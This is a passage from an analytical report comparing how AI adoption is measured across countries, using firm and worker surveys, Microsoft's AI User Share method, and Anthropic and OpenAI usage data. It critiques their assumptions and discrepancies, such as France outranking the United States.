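The widest gap is in text generation, the kind of AI an executive is most likely to use personally. This fits the suspicion that executives who have just described their own use then report it as the firm's. But the executive survey's rates are weighted by employment, and they come from almost a year later, when text generation was spreading very fast. In the Netherlands, the share of firms using it rose from 8% in 2025 to 28% in 2026, according to the national statistical office's *AI-gebruik bedrijven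 ruim verdubbeld, sterkste toename in mkb* (CBS, 2026). Germany's overall rate of AI use also rose, to 37% in 2026, according to the federal statistical office's *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (Destatis, 2026). A fairer comparison for Germany is therefore between the executive survey's 65% and the official 37%, which leaves 28 points to explain instead of 39.

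The executive surveys are more useful for comparing countries than for measuring the level of adoption, because their questions are very similar in each country. The American rate of 78% is well above the German rate of 65%, and American firms also lead on the production question. Europe's rate is higher only when its firms answer a broader question than American firms do.

### A matched survey of workers

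The best comparison of the United States and Europe comes from Bick and colleagues' surveys of workers in the United States and six European countries. They chose Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy because they are Europe's largest economies, and Sweden and the Netherlands because they do well in the European Commission's index of digital development. The first round, in May and June 2025, had about 5,000 respondents per country, and the second, in January and February 2026, had about 3,000.

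Respondents were aged 18 to 67 (18 to 63 in France) and had worked in the previous week. They came from a commercial survey company's online panel. The researchers weighted the answers so that each sample matched its country's workforce in characteristics such as age, sex, education, income and region. Everyone answered the same questions about AI, taken from the Real-Time Population Survey.

The order of the questions affected reported use even here. Respondents who were first asked whether they had heard of generative AI reported less use than those who were asked about use straight away. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people denied having heard of it to finish the survey faster. They adjusted the weights to correct for this, including in the 2025 round, where everyone was first asked whether they had heard of it.

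In early 2026, 43% of workers in the United States used generative AI for their job, more than in any of the six European countries, where the share ranged from 25.6% in Italy to 36.3% in the United Kingdom. The American share had also risen the most since the previous spring, by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points or less in Germany, France and Italy.

The difference in intensity is larger. Americans spent 5.2% of all working hours using generative AI, roughly twice the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. More Americans use AI, and they use it for longer. These figures are approximate because respondents chose from broad bands of time. The researchers counted one to four hours a day as two and a half hours, and anything over four hours as four.

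An online panel may attract unusually keen users of technology in one country but not in another, and weighting by age and education would not remove the difference. Eurostat's household survey provides a partial check. National offices interview people aged 16 to 74 each year. In 2025 they began asking whether people had used generative AI in the previous three months, and whether it was for private purposes, work or formal education.

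Adoption rates from the two surveys have a correlation of 0.88 across the countries that both cover. They differ by 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but by 9.9 points in Germany and 12.5 in Italy. The household survey's figure for Italy may be too low. It found that 19.9% of people had used AI in the previous three months, while a separate Italian survey a year earlier found that 20.1% had used it in the previous month. The American lead over Sweden and the Netherlands is therefore more certain than the exact size of its lead over Germany and Italy.

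The household survey's headline figure is also easy to misuse. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), a study of generative AI in European workplaces, cites the survey's finding that 32.7% of Europeans used generative AI in 2025. This is almost the same as the 32% of European workers in the matched survey, but it includes students and pensioners and counts use for any purpose. Of the users in the household survey, 46.1% used AI for work, or about 15% of everyone aged 16 to 74.

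### What accounts for the gap

Americans might use AI more because more of them have the kinds of jobs where AI is useful. Bick and colleagues tested this with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a standard method for splitting a difference between two groups into two parts:

gap = (European mix − American mix) × American adoption rates + European mix × (European adoption rates − American adoption rates)

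The "mix" is the make-up of the workforce by age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size. The first part of the formula is the difference in AI use that would remain if each type of worker in Europe used AI as much as the same type does in the United States. The second part is the difference in AI use between European and American workers of the same type.

As a simplified example, suppose half of American workers have office jobs and 60% of those use AI, compared with 30% of other workers. The American rate is then 45%. If only 40% of workers in another country have office jobs, applying the American rate for each type of job to that country's workforce gives 42%. If the country's actual rate is 35%, three points of the ten-point gap come from the mix of jobs, and the other seven come from people in similar jobs using AI less.

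In both rounds of the survey combined, the adoption rate among employees in the six European countries averaged 10.9 percentage points below that in the United States. Differences in the mix of workers and firms accounted for 6.1 points, or 55%, of this gap. About two-thirds of the 6.1 points came from occupation, industry and firm size, and the rest from age, education and sex. The results varied widely between countries. With an American mix of workers and firms, Sweden would have almost the same adoption rate as the United States, but the United Kingdom would have an even lower one than it does now.

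When the analysis also included whether workers said their employer encouraged them to use AI, the full set of characteristics explained over 95% of the gap with the United States in five of the six countries, and 67% in the United Kingdom. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. Since this and the 55% explained by the other characteristics add up to more than the whole gap, the two explanations must overlap. Employers probably encourage AI use most in the industries and occupations where it is already common.

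Among workers who had no AI training and no tools from their employer, 47% of those who were encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who were not. Among workers who had tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used AI. Training made no difference once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools. In the United States, 42% of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

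None of this proves that encouragement causes people to use AI. The decomposition shows only that the gap nearly disappears when the researchers compare workers who give the same answer about their employer. A manager may instead start to encourage AI after seeing that half the team already uses it. Workers also report both the encouragement and their own use, and those who use AI every day are more likely to remember an email from management about it. Or the firm may do work that AI is good at, in which case managers and workers would take it up independently. Even detailed categories of occupation and industry would miss much of this.

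Two other findings do suggest that something about workplaces matters. Americans' rate of AI use is 18% to 68% higher than the European countries' at work, but only 11% to 41% higher outside work. General American enthusiasm for AI would not obviously produce this pattern. There is also no American lead in workplaces with fewer than 10 employees, where there is the least management to encourage AI use. A convincing test would have employers encourage a randomly chosen part of their staff to use AI, then compare how much that group and the rest used it.

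Henseke gives more weight to the workers themselves. He used the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which is based on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Within the same occupation, people in jobs well suited to AI were more likely to take it up if they had a degree, did more abstract work or had more say in decisions at their workplace. He sees this as consistent with workers often adopting AI on their own initiative. The survey had no question about encouragement from managers, so his data cannot show whether encouragement would matter less after accounting for these other factors. Workers with more say in decisions may also get more encouragement from their managers to experiment.

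### Checking firms' answers against workers'

Henseke's data also allow an independent check of the Eurostat enterprise survey. If firms' answers reflect real use, more workers should report using AI in countries where more firms do. Across 31 European countries in 2024, the correlation between firms' and workers' reported use was 0.87. Across 303 combinations of country and industry, it was 0.86. This is reassuring because the two surveys differed in respondents, questions and interview method.

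Slovenia was an exception. Its firms reported about as much AI use as German and Austrian firms, but the share of workers who reported using it was only about half as large. In Italy, Portugal, Serbia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, workers also reported less use than firms' answers would predict. Henseke suggests that where firms report much more use than workers do, AI may be running in background systems that employees never see. Where workers report more, they may be using chatbots without their firm's involvement.

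A high correlation supports the ranking of countries but is little evidence of the level of adoption. If every firm in Europe had reported twice as much AI use, the correlation would be the same. Henseke also compares levels, and finds that 13.8% of employees in comparable EU organisations used AI in 2024, very close to the 13.5% of firms that did. But the share of employees and the share of firms can differ even when both are accurate, so their closeness is not further evidence that either is right. The same applies to the finding by Bick and colleagues that worker adoption exceeds firm adoption by only four percentage points on average in their surveys.

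The check makes Eurostat's ranking of European countries more credible, but it cannot show where American firms belong in that ranking because the European Working Conditions Survey does not cover the United States.

### The readings for 2026

Several national statistical offices have published results for 2026, and they show much faster growth than the year before. Finland has the highest rate. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose 17 points in a year to 55%, and that 83% of firms with at least 100 employees use it. At the low end, Latvia's rate rose 6.3 points to 18.5%, according to *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), from the country's statistical office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde.

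| Country | 2025 | 2026 | Smallest firms covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 10 employees | Statistics Finland |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 10 employees | Destatis |
| Spain | – | 33.6% | 10 employees | INE |
| Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% | 10 employees | Centrālā statistikas pārvalde |
| Netherlands | 18% | 41% (provisional) | 2 employees | Telecompaper |

The Finnish, German, Spanish and Latvian figures come from national versions of the Eurostat survey, so they are reasonably comparable with one another. The Dutch figure of 41% is not comparable with them. It includes very small firms, so the Dutch rate on Eurostat's definition is probably higher. Finland introduced a new industry classification with this release, so comparisons of Finnish industries with earlier years need care.

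Finland's lead over Latvia grew from about 26 percentage points to 36.5 in a single year, but the Finnish rate was about three times the Latvian one in both years. Whether Latvia is falling behind therefore depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio.

In Finland, 55% of firms use AI, but only 27% have written guidelines or practices for using it, according to Tilastokeskus' Finnish-language release, *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026). The most common AI technology is the analysis of written text, which 44% of firms use. AI use ranges from 32% of firms in construction to 96% in the industry group that covers publishing, telecommunications and IT services.

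Two other official figures measure something different from those in the table above. A UK government survey puts adoption at 32%, up from 16%. Britain is outside the Eurostat survey, and Bick and colleagues had to take their British figures for firms from a separate survey of management practices, so the 32% cannot be added to the table. The European Commission's Eurobarometer survey found that 42% of small and medium-sized firms used AI or "algorithmic management", as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Algorithmic management covers digital systems that help managers schedule, monitor or assign work, and some of these involve no AI.

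The American rate still looks too low next to the European ones. In March 2026, the BTOS put it at 18.9%, about the same as Latvia's and half of Germany's. Yet American workers were well ahead of German workers in the matched survey a few weeks earlier, and American executives reported more use than German executives did. The BTOS probably still counts fewer users than it would with Eurostat's list. Until the Census Bureau uses that list to survey American firms, or Eurostat asks European firms the American question, the worker survey is the better guide to whether the United States or Europe is ahead.

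## Microsoft's estimate of AI users in 147 economies

The matched worker survey covers seven countries, and most of the world has no survey like it. As a substitute, Microsoft now publishes AI User Share every quarter, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI in each of 147 economies. It ranks France fourth in the world and the United States 21st, which contradicts the worker survey, where American workers report more AI use than French workers do.

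### From website visits to a national rate

Microsoft can observe AI use directly mainly on Windows computers and tablets, and only among people who agree to share their data. It has to estimate the rest. Misra and colleagues describe a calculation with six steps:

1. Find the share of Windows users who visited at least one of 19 AI sites or apps, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot.
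2. Leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in the month.
3. Where unusually few users share their data, blend the country's rate with the global average.
4. Multiply by a factor for how common computers and tablets are in the country. This gives the share of working-age people who use AI on such a device, which the paper calls desktop use.
5. Multiply the desktop share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. This gives the share who use AI on a phone.
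6. Add the two shares and subtract an estimate of the people who do both.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) clarifies two of these rules. A single visit makes someone a user, so the estimate does not distinguish people who tried AI once from those who use it daily. The 90 minutes include all of a person's computer activity that Microsoft records, not just time spent with AI.

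The blending in step 3 depends on the opt-in rate, the share of users who send Microsoft their data. If *r* is a country's opt-in rate divided by the global average opt-in rate, then:

blended rate = *r* × country's own rate + (1 − *r*) × global average rate

If *r* is above 1, Microsoft uses the country's own rate unchanged. If *r* is 0.1, nine-tenths of the blended rate is the global average, and what people in the country do hardly matters. Step 6 uses a simple formula for the overlap:

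AI User Share = desktop share + phone share − (desktop share × phone share)

To see how the steps combine, suppose that 40% of a country's Windows users visit AI sites, the global average is 20%, and the country's opt-in rate is half the world average. The blended rate is then 30%. A device factor of 0.8 reduces this to 24% of working-age people using AI on a desktop. With a mobile factor of 1, another 24% use it on a phone. The overlap is 24% of 24%, or about 6%, so the total is about 42%.

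With a mobile factor of 0.5, only 12% use AI on a phone, the overlap is about 3%, and the total is 33%. This one assumption about phones changes the country's estimate by nine percentage points, even though computer use is the same. In the paper's 2025 ranking, nine points separate fourth place from fifteenth.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Microsoft takes the mobile factor from StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times its regional average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead. The method assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their browsing. Misra and colleagues accept that this assumption is hard to validate, but point out that the scaling does not affect the underlying desktop trends.

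Microsoft's headline figures combine desktop and phone use, so they can change when browsing habits do. In the invented country, raising the mobile factor from 1.0 to 1.1 would add 1.8 points to the total with no change in desktop use. By comparison, the world figure rose by only one point in the second quarter of 2026. If Microsoft updates the factor each quarter, some of the small movements in its rankings may come from StatCounter's data.

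The overlap formula assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues say that the real overlap is probably larger, which could make the final estimate slightly too high. "Slightly" seems to understate the possible error. If half of the desktop users in the invented country also used AI on their phones, the overlap would be 12% and the total would be 36% instead of 42%.

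The device factor needs the most explanation, because the paper's summary formula describes it as the percentage of the population with a desktop device, and it is something else. Microsoft counts the Windows devices active in a month, divides by Windows' share of the market to estimate the number of all computers and tablets, and divides again by the working-age population. Since one person may have a work computer and a home laptop, the result can exceed one device per person. Microsoft therefore rescales it:

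device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

The country with the fewest devices per person gets a factor of 0.1, and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. If, again with invented numbers, the lowest ratio is 0.05 devices per person and the 90th percentile is 0.85, a country with 0.45 gets a factor of 0.55. That country's factor would fall if people in the best-equipped countries bought more computers, even if its own ratio stayed the same.

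Misra and colleagues added the minimum of 0.1 because countries with little technology would otherwise get "unrealistically low" estimates. The estimates for the poorest countries therefore depend partly on what the researchers considered realistic, which affects the paper's comparison of economies by internet access. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access, AI User Share averaged 9%, compared with 17% across all 111 countries that had enough data for their own estimate. Among people with internet access, however, the share was 23% in those 15 economies and 20% in the others. In Zambia, AI users made up 12% of the working-age population but 34% of those online.

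Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier in these countries is a lack of access, not a lack of demand. They may well be right, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Countries with little internet access probably also have few computers, so the minimum factor would raise their estimates the most. People who are online there are also likely to be richer and better educated than those who are not, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that newly connected people may behave differently.

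The device factor also makes it harder to interpret the paper's finding that AI use rises with national income. The rank correlation between the two is very strong, at 0.83, but people in richer countries own more computers, and the formula multiplies by computer ownership. If 30% of Windows users visited AI sites in both a rich country and a poor one, the rich country would have a desktop share of 30% with a device factor of 1, and the poor country would have a share of 6% with a factor of 0.2. The correlation is not spurious, because lacking a computer is a real obstacle to using AI, but it cannot show how AI use would vary with income if everyone had the same equipment.

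### Results up to the second quarter of 2026

Microsoft released its second-quarter figures on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). News accounts of the release agree on a worldwide adoption rate of 18.8%, up from 17.8% in the first quarter, but differ on the rate for the United Arab Emirates, which ranked first. RYT9 and *مايكروسوفت* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper الاتحاد, put it at 73.3%. A Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), puts it at 70.1%.

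The higher figure for the UAE, 73.3%, is almost certainly correct. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the UAE 70.1% for the first quarter, when Singapore was at 63.4%. Singapore then rose to 64.3%, so if the UAE had stayed at 70.1%, its lead would have shrunk from 6.7 points to 5.8. But *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the lead grew. It grows only with the 73.3% figure, which puts the UAE nine points ahead. The Chinese report seems to have repeated the previous quarter's number.

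Rakt (2026) reports in *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA* that France reached 49.6% and moved up to fourth place. South Korea made the largest gain in percentage points and is now 12th, according to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*.

| Economy | 2025 method paper | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
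| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| World | 15% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

For the first column, Misra and colleagues pooled data going back to late 2024 instead of using a single quarter, so their figures are lower than the latest month's would be in any country where use was growing. The growth from the first column to the second therefore covers a longer period than the time between the two publications.

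The rate of AI use in the United States rose by 1.7 points in the quarter, faster than the world rate, but the country stayed 21st because rates in the countries ranked near it also rose. MediaPost's headline says that the United States has stalled, which is true only of its rank. The country was 24th at the end of 2025, with a rate of 28.3%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026).

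Whether the gap between rich and poor countries is growing also depends on how one measures it. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts first-quarter AI use at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. For the second quarter, 凤凰网 gives 28.8% and 16.2%. The difference grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, which news accounts describe as a widening divide, but the ratio stayed at about 1.8.

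In the 2025 paper, Microsoft gave 36 of the 147 economies a regional average because it had too little data on them. Nigeria, Ghana and Niger all have a rate of 8.71%, although Ghana's income per person is more than three times Niger's. These rates can't be used to rank the three countries.

Calculations that use such averages can go wrong. Uganda, for example, is assigned a rate of 6.37%. Dividing this by the small share of Ugandans who are online gives a rate of 66% among internet users, higher than Singapore's. The paper includes that figure in its country table and marks the underlying rate as regional.

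### Why France and the United States change places

The worker survey of early 2026 found that 43% of workers in the United States used AI at work, compared with no more than 36.3% in any of the six European countries, including France. Microsoft's figures from a few months later are 33.0% for the United States and 49.6% for France. Some of this discrepancy may arise because the two sources cover different people and different kinds of use, but it is unclear whether that is enough to explain why they rank the United States and France in opposite order.

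Private use does not seem to explain France's lead over the United States in Microsoft's estimate. In the survey, Americans' rate of use outside work was also at least 11% higher than in any of the European countries. Microsoft includes people without jobs, such as students, whom the survey leaves out, but those in France would have to use AI at an extraordinarily high rate to put the country so far ahead.

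By a rough calculation, about 96% of French people without jobs would have to use AI for France to reach 49.6%. This assumes that seven in ten people aged 15 to 64 have a job in both countries, that Americans with and without jobs are equally likely to use AI, and that French workers are a tenth less likely to use it than American workers. Starting from Microsoft's 33.0% for the United States, about 30% of French workers would use AI, which would contribute 21 points to the French total. The other 29 points would have to come from the three in ten people without jobs. Different assumptions would change this share, but not enough to make it believable.

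Phone use is easier to check because StatCounter publishes its traffic ratios. Suppose the two countries had the same desktop share and differed only in the mobile factor. If France's factor were 1, the desktop share would be 29% in both countries, and the American factor would have to be about 0.2. Americans would then browse five times as much on computers as on phones, which is hard to believe when nearly all of them have smartphones. For computer ownership alone to explain the gap, the American device factor would have to be less than two-thirds of the French one. That is also unlikely, but Microsoft does not publish the device counts needed to check it.

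Most of the gap must therefore already be present in the blended rates. In Microsoft's data, French Windows users visit the 19 AI sites much more often than American Windows users do. There are several possible reasons, and the published method allows only a partial check of each.

The people who share their data may differ from those who do not. Misra and colleagues say that in parts of Europe the vast majority of users opt out, but do not give opt-in rates by country. If France is one of those places, its figure comes from a small group of users who chose to share their data. The blending formula pulls every country with a low opt-in rate towards the global average. If French use is above that average, blending lowers the French estimate, so it cannot have created France's lead.

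Windows users may also represent one country better than the other. Microsoft assumes that people with Macs use AI as much as people with Windows computers. If Macs are more common in the United States and their owners use AI more than Windows users do, the method will miss more AI use there than in the other country. StatCounter's market shares measure how common Macs are, but not how much their owners use AI.

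A third possibility is that Americans more often use AI inside office programs and company systems, which the estimate excludes. In the worker survey, American employees were far more likely than French ones to have both AI tools and encouragement from their employer. Someone who uses only an assistant built into her company's software counts as a user in the survey but may not in Microsoft's data, while someone who opens ChatGPT in a browser counts in both. This explanation seems the most promising because it is based on a known exclusion and a measured difference between the countries. But no one has tested it, and the published data do not show how many Americans use only the excluded tools.

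The survey is more reliable than Microsoft's estimate for comparing French and American workers. People in both countries answered the same questions, and the French results were close to those of Eurostat's household survey. France's lead in Microsoft's estimate is based on raw rates that no outsider can inspect.

### Other checks against surveys

Like France, Spain is in a surprising position. The 2025 paper puts it at 39.7%, well ahead of Denmark at 26.6% and Finland at 25.6%. Yet Denmark and Finland were among the leaders in Eurostat's survey of firms that year, and European countries generally rank in a similar order whether firms or workers are surveyed.

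Misra and colleagues notice that measured AI use in Denmark and the United States is lower than their incomes would predict. They describe both countries as underperforming and suggest that public opinion, education, workplace use or regulation might be responsible. Another possible explanation, based on the surveys, is that the measure undercounts AI use in both countries. If very few Danes share their data, for instance, blending would pull a high Danish rate down towards the world average.

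Microsoft's ranking of South Korea above the United States agrees better with survey data. *한국, AI 업무활용률 '최고'… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서* (송, 2026) reports that 66.5% of the 16,342 workers in a Bank of Korea survey in August and September 2026 used generative AI for work, and gives a comparable figure of 43% for the United States. Microsoft's estimates are 40.6% for South Korea and 33.0% for the United States.

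Microsoft's estimates are still lower than the survey results. If seven in ten South Koreans of working age have jobs, those who use AI at work would make up 47% of the age group, which is more than Microsoft's estimate for all kinds of use, including study and private use. The gap is larger in the United States, where Harvard University's tracker found that 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026. Some respondents probably overstate their use, and surveys can count AI features that Microsoft excludes. But the overlap formula tends to make Microsoft's estimates too high, which makes these two large gaps striking.

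The paper's own checks are less demanding. Misra and colleagues report that their top five countries all rank in the top 20 of several other AI indices, but one of those indices measures how ready governments are for AI, not how many people use it. To support their finding of high demand in developing countries, they also cite Google searches for "ChatGPT", which are unusually common in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama. Their table supports this for Pakistan, where 33% of people online use AI, but not for Sri Lanka (12%) or Peru (16%), which are both below the 20% average for countries with better internet access.

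### What the measure is good for

Microsoft acknowledges many of these problems. It writes that "no single metric is perfect, and this one is no exception", and plans to add other indicators over time. Misra and colleagues warn that the data overrepresent desktop computers and Microsoft's customers, and suggest adding data from mobile apps and web traffic. The published method may also no longer be current, since Microsoft's 2026 description lists internet penetration among its adjustments, but the paper's formula has no such term.

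The argument for using the measure anyway is that the alternatives are often worse. Asking the same survey questions in more than 100 countries would be expensive, and no one has done it every quarter. Microsoft applies one method everywhere, records what people do instead of what they remember, and includes people without internet access in the denominator. The World Bank's ranking by ChatGPT traffic per internet user put Brunei, Suriname, and St. Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because a few heavy users can inflate the average in a very small country. Microsoft reduces that risk by counting users instead of visits and by grouping countries with fewer than two million people.

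The estimate also picks up changes quickly. It showed a jump in AI use after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, which a yearly survey would have reported many months later. Large changes like this, or South Korea's rise from 25.9% to 40.6%, are much safer to interpret than a difference in level between two countries. A country's share of Mac owners and its opt-in rate probably change slowly, so they distort its growth less than its rank.

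Without collecting new data, Microsoft could make the levels easier to judge by publishing each country's opt-in rate, device factor and mobile factor alongside the raw rate. Outsiders could then recalculate the French and American figures and see which step puts France ahead.

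## Claude and ChatGPT usage records as country data

Microsoft counts visits to AI websites but does not measure what people do there. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hold records of conversations, and both now publish figures by country. But each company has data only on its own customers, so its figures reflect both how much a country uses AI and how popular that company's product is there. The United Arab Emirates, first in Microsoft's ranking, was not among the top 20 countries for Claude in August 2025.

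### What the companies can and cannot see

Surveys of AI use rely on respondents' memory, whereas AI companies have the conversations themselves and can count them, sort them by task and check how much of the work users handed over. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed one million Claude conversations from a single week in August 2025 in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Coding tasks made up over half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. Legal requests were five times as common in Brazil as worldwide.

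Usage records also show how often people use a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* compares countries by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer. Among more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading countries use three times as many reasoning tokens per person as the lagging ones.

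The companies know much less about who the users are. OpenAI relies on the ages users report and guesses their gender from their first names. Neither company can tell whether a user also uses a rival's product, or whether someone who left has switched to a rival or stopped using AI.

Usage records also cannot measure what the work was worth. In a second report with country data, Anthropic (2026) had Claude estimate how long each task would take. The average was 3.1 hours for a person working alone and 15 minutes with Claude. Claude also judged that it had succeeded in 67% of conversations. These figures are a model's guesses about its own usefulness. The records don't show what happened after the conversation, so the estimated time saving is the same whether the finished work is used or thrown away.

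### Sorting conversations without reading them

Both companies use a language model to sort the conversations, so their researchers do not have to read them. Anthropic gives Claude anonymised transcripts and asks it set questions, such as which task in O*NET, an American government database of occupations, best fits the conversation. Anthropic then drops any group with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

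According to *Download data and methodology*, OpenAI first uses a model to remove personal details from the text and detaches the text from the user's account. A smaller model then classifies each message, with up to ten earlier messages as context. For example, it must label a message 1 if it is likely to be part of someone's job and 0 if not. Before publishing the totals, OpenAI adds random noise to them, a technique called differential privacy, so that no one can use them to learn about a particular message.

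Each company checked its classifiers against human judgement, but neither used a representative sample. Anthropic used a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and OpenAI used public conversations with another chatbot. The results also depend on which model classifies the conversations. When Appel and colleagues classified the same conversations with two versions of Claude, the share in which users delegated the task was 49% with one version and 45% with the other, a large difference when tracking a trend of a few points. The choice of model does not affect the country totals, which require only a count and a location.

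### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic compares countries with its AI Usage Index:

index = country's share of Claude conversations ÷ country's share of the population aged 15 to 64

An index value of 2 means that a country's share of Claude use is twice its share of the world's working-age population. In August 2025 the United States accounted for 21.6% of conversations. It has about 4% of the world's working-age people, so its index should be above 5, but the published value is 3.62.

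The denominator seems to be the explanation. Dividing 21.6 by 3.62 shows that Anthropic put the American share of the population at about 6%. The same calculation for India (7.2 ÷ 0.27) gives about 27%, although India has less than a fifth of the world's working-age people. Both results fit a denominator that covers roughly 70% of the world. Anthropic probably left out China, Russia and other countries where it does not offer Claude, even though its summary of the report refers to the world's working population.

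Leaving these countries out lowers every other country's index by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. But an index of 1 is then the average for the countries covered, not for the world. If Anthropic launched Claude in a populous country where few people took it up, the index would rise in every other country even if people in those countries used Claude no more than before.

Israel came first in August 2025, at 7.00, followed by Singapore (4.57), Australia (4.10), New Zealand (4.05), South Korea (3.73) and the United States. Canada was at 2.91, the United Kingdom at 2.67 and Germany at 1.84. Indonesia (0.36), India (0.27) and Nigeria (0.20) were far below 1.

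The positions of small countries are uncertain. Malta is in the top 20 with 283 sampled conversations, so its index of 2.83 has a margin of error of about 12% either way. Because Anthropic counts conversations, not people, a few very active accounts can also distort the index. Within the United States, Utah had nearly the highest use per person, and Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of its activity might come from coordinated abuse. After further checks, they concluded that this did not explain their results.

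Across countries, Claude use rises by about 0.7% with each 1% increase in GDP per working-age person. A country with twice the income of another would therefore use Claude about 1.6 times as much, and one with ten times the income about five times as much. Income accounts for 71% of the variation between countries in this calculation. This does not show how Claude use would change if a country became richer, because rich countries also have more office work and better internet connections.

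Appel and colleagues also found that people in countries with low use delegate more, even for the same kinds of task. Anthropic's summary overstates this result by linking a 1% increase in use to roughly 3% less automation (its term for delegating a task). In the underlying analysis, automation is about three percentage points lower when the index is one whole point higher, which is roughly how far Canada scores above France.

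The second report, published in January 2026, covers a week in November 2025. The United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea had the most total use. Countries with 1% higher income per person again had 0.7% higher use per person. Anthropic found no sign that countries with low use were catching up or falling further behind. Denmark's index fell from 2.31 to 2.1, but Danes did not necessarily use Claude less. The index compares shares of a total, so a country's value falls whenever use grows faster elsewhere.

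Anthropic released another set of country data for February 2026. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) took larger samples and separated ordinary chats from Cowork, its product for delegating longer tasks. It also reported the first results of a user survey, which could eventually provide some of the information missing from the usage records.

### OpenAI's country rankings

OpenAI ranks countries by the number of ChatGPT messages per person, but does not publish the numbers. Its first ranking, released in February 2026, covers 2025 and includes only countries with at least five million people. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI divides by the whole population, including children and pensioners. This lowers the rank of countries with many children, since the sample excludes users who say they are under 18.

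The 2025 sample contained 100,000 messages a month. A country that sends one in every 10,000 messages would contribute about ten a month, so its rank for the year would depend on about 120 messages and the added noise. OpenAI also excludes people who opted out of having their messages used for training. If opting out is more common in some countries than in others, the ranking will be wrong for much the same reason that Microsoft's can be.

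OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists the ten countries that rose the most in rank in the first quarter. Japan went from 43rd to 35th, Brazil from 47th to 42nd and Austria from 15th to 11th. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most among 144 countries in the second quarter. The most recent edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), uses messages up to September 2026.

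OpenAI concludes from the second-quarter ranks that the adoption gap is closing, but ranks don't measure the size of the gap. A country may climb five places by overtaking countries with similar usage while the leaders pull further ahead. OpenAI's counts of weekly users are better evidence, and they have grown fastest since July 2023 in Africa, Asia and less developed countries. But fast growth from a low base can still leave the gap in percentage points wider than before.

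The three companies describe the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries differently. OpenAI reports that it is narrowing, Anthropic that it is stable, and Microsoft's figures show it growing in percentage points but not as a ratio. All three could be right. OpenAI's free plan and its cheap Go plan may have helped ChatGPT spread faster in poorer countries than AI in general has.

### When one product is popular

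Suppose two countries of the same size each have 100 AI conversations a day for every 100 inhabitants. In the first, 85 of these are with ChatGPT, 5 with Claude and 10 with other products. In the second, 60 are with ChatGPT, 15 with Claude and 25 with others. Although the two countries use AI equally, Anthropic's data would correctly show three times as much Claude use in the second, and OpenAI's would correctly show about 40% more ChatGPT use in the first.

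ChatGPT is probably much more popular relative to Claude in Austria than in Japan. In August 2025, Japan's Claude index was 1.86, while Austria was in a group of countries with values between 0.89 and 1.71. At the end of that year, however, Austria was 28 places above Japan in OpenAI's ranking. Some of the difference comes from the denominators, because Japan has an unusually large number of pensioners and dividing by the whole population lowers its use by roughly a tenth relative to Austria's. That could cancel most of Japan's lead in Claude use, but it is unlikely to account for 28 places.

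The bias is worse for a product with a small market share. If ChatGPT's share varied between 60% and 80% from country to country, OpenAI's data could misstate the ratio of AI use between two countries by a third at most. If Claude's share varied between 2% and 6%, Anthropic's data could misstate it by a factor of three.

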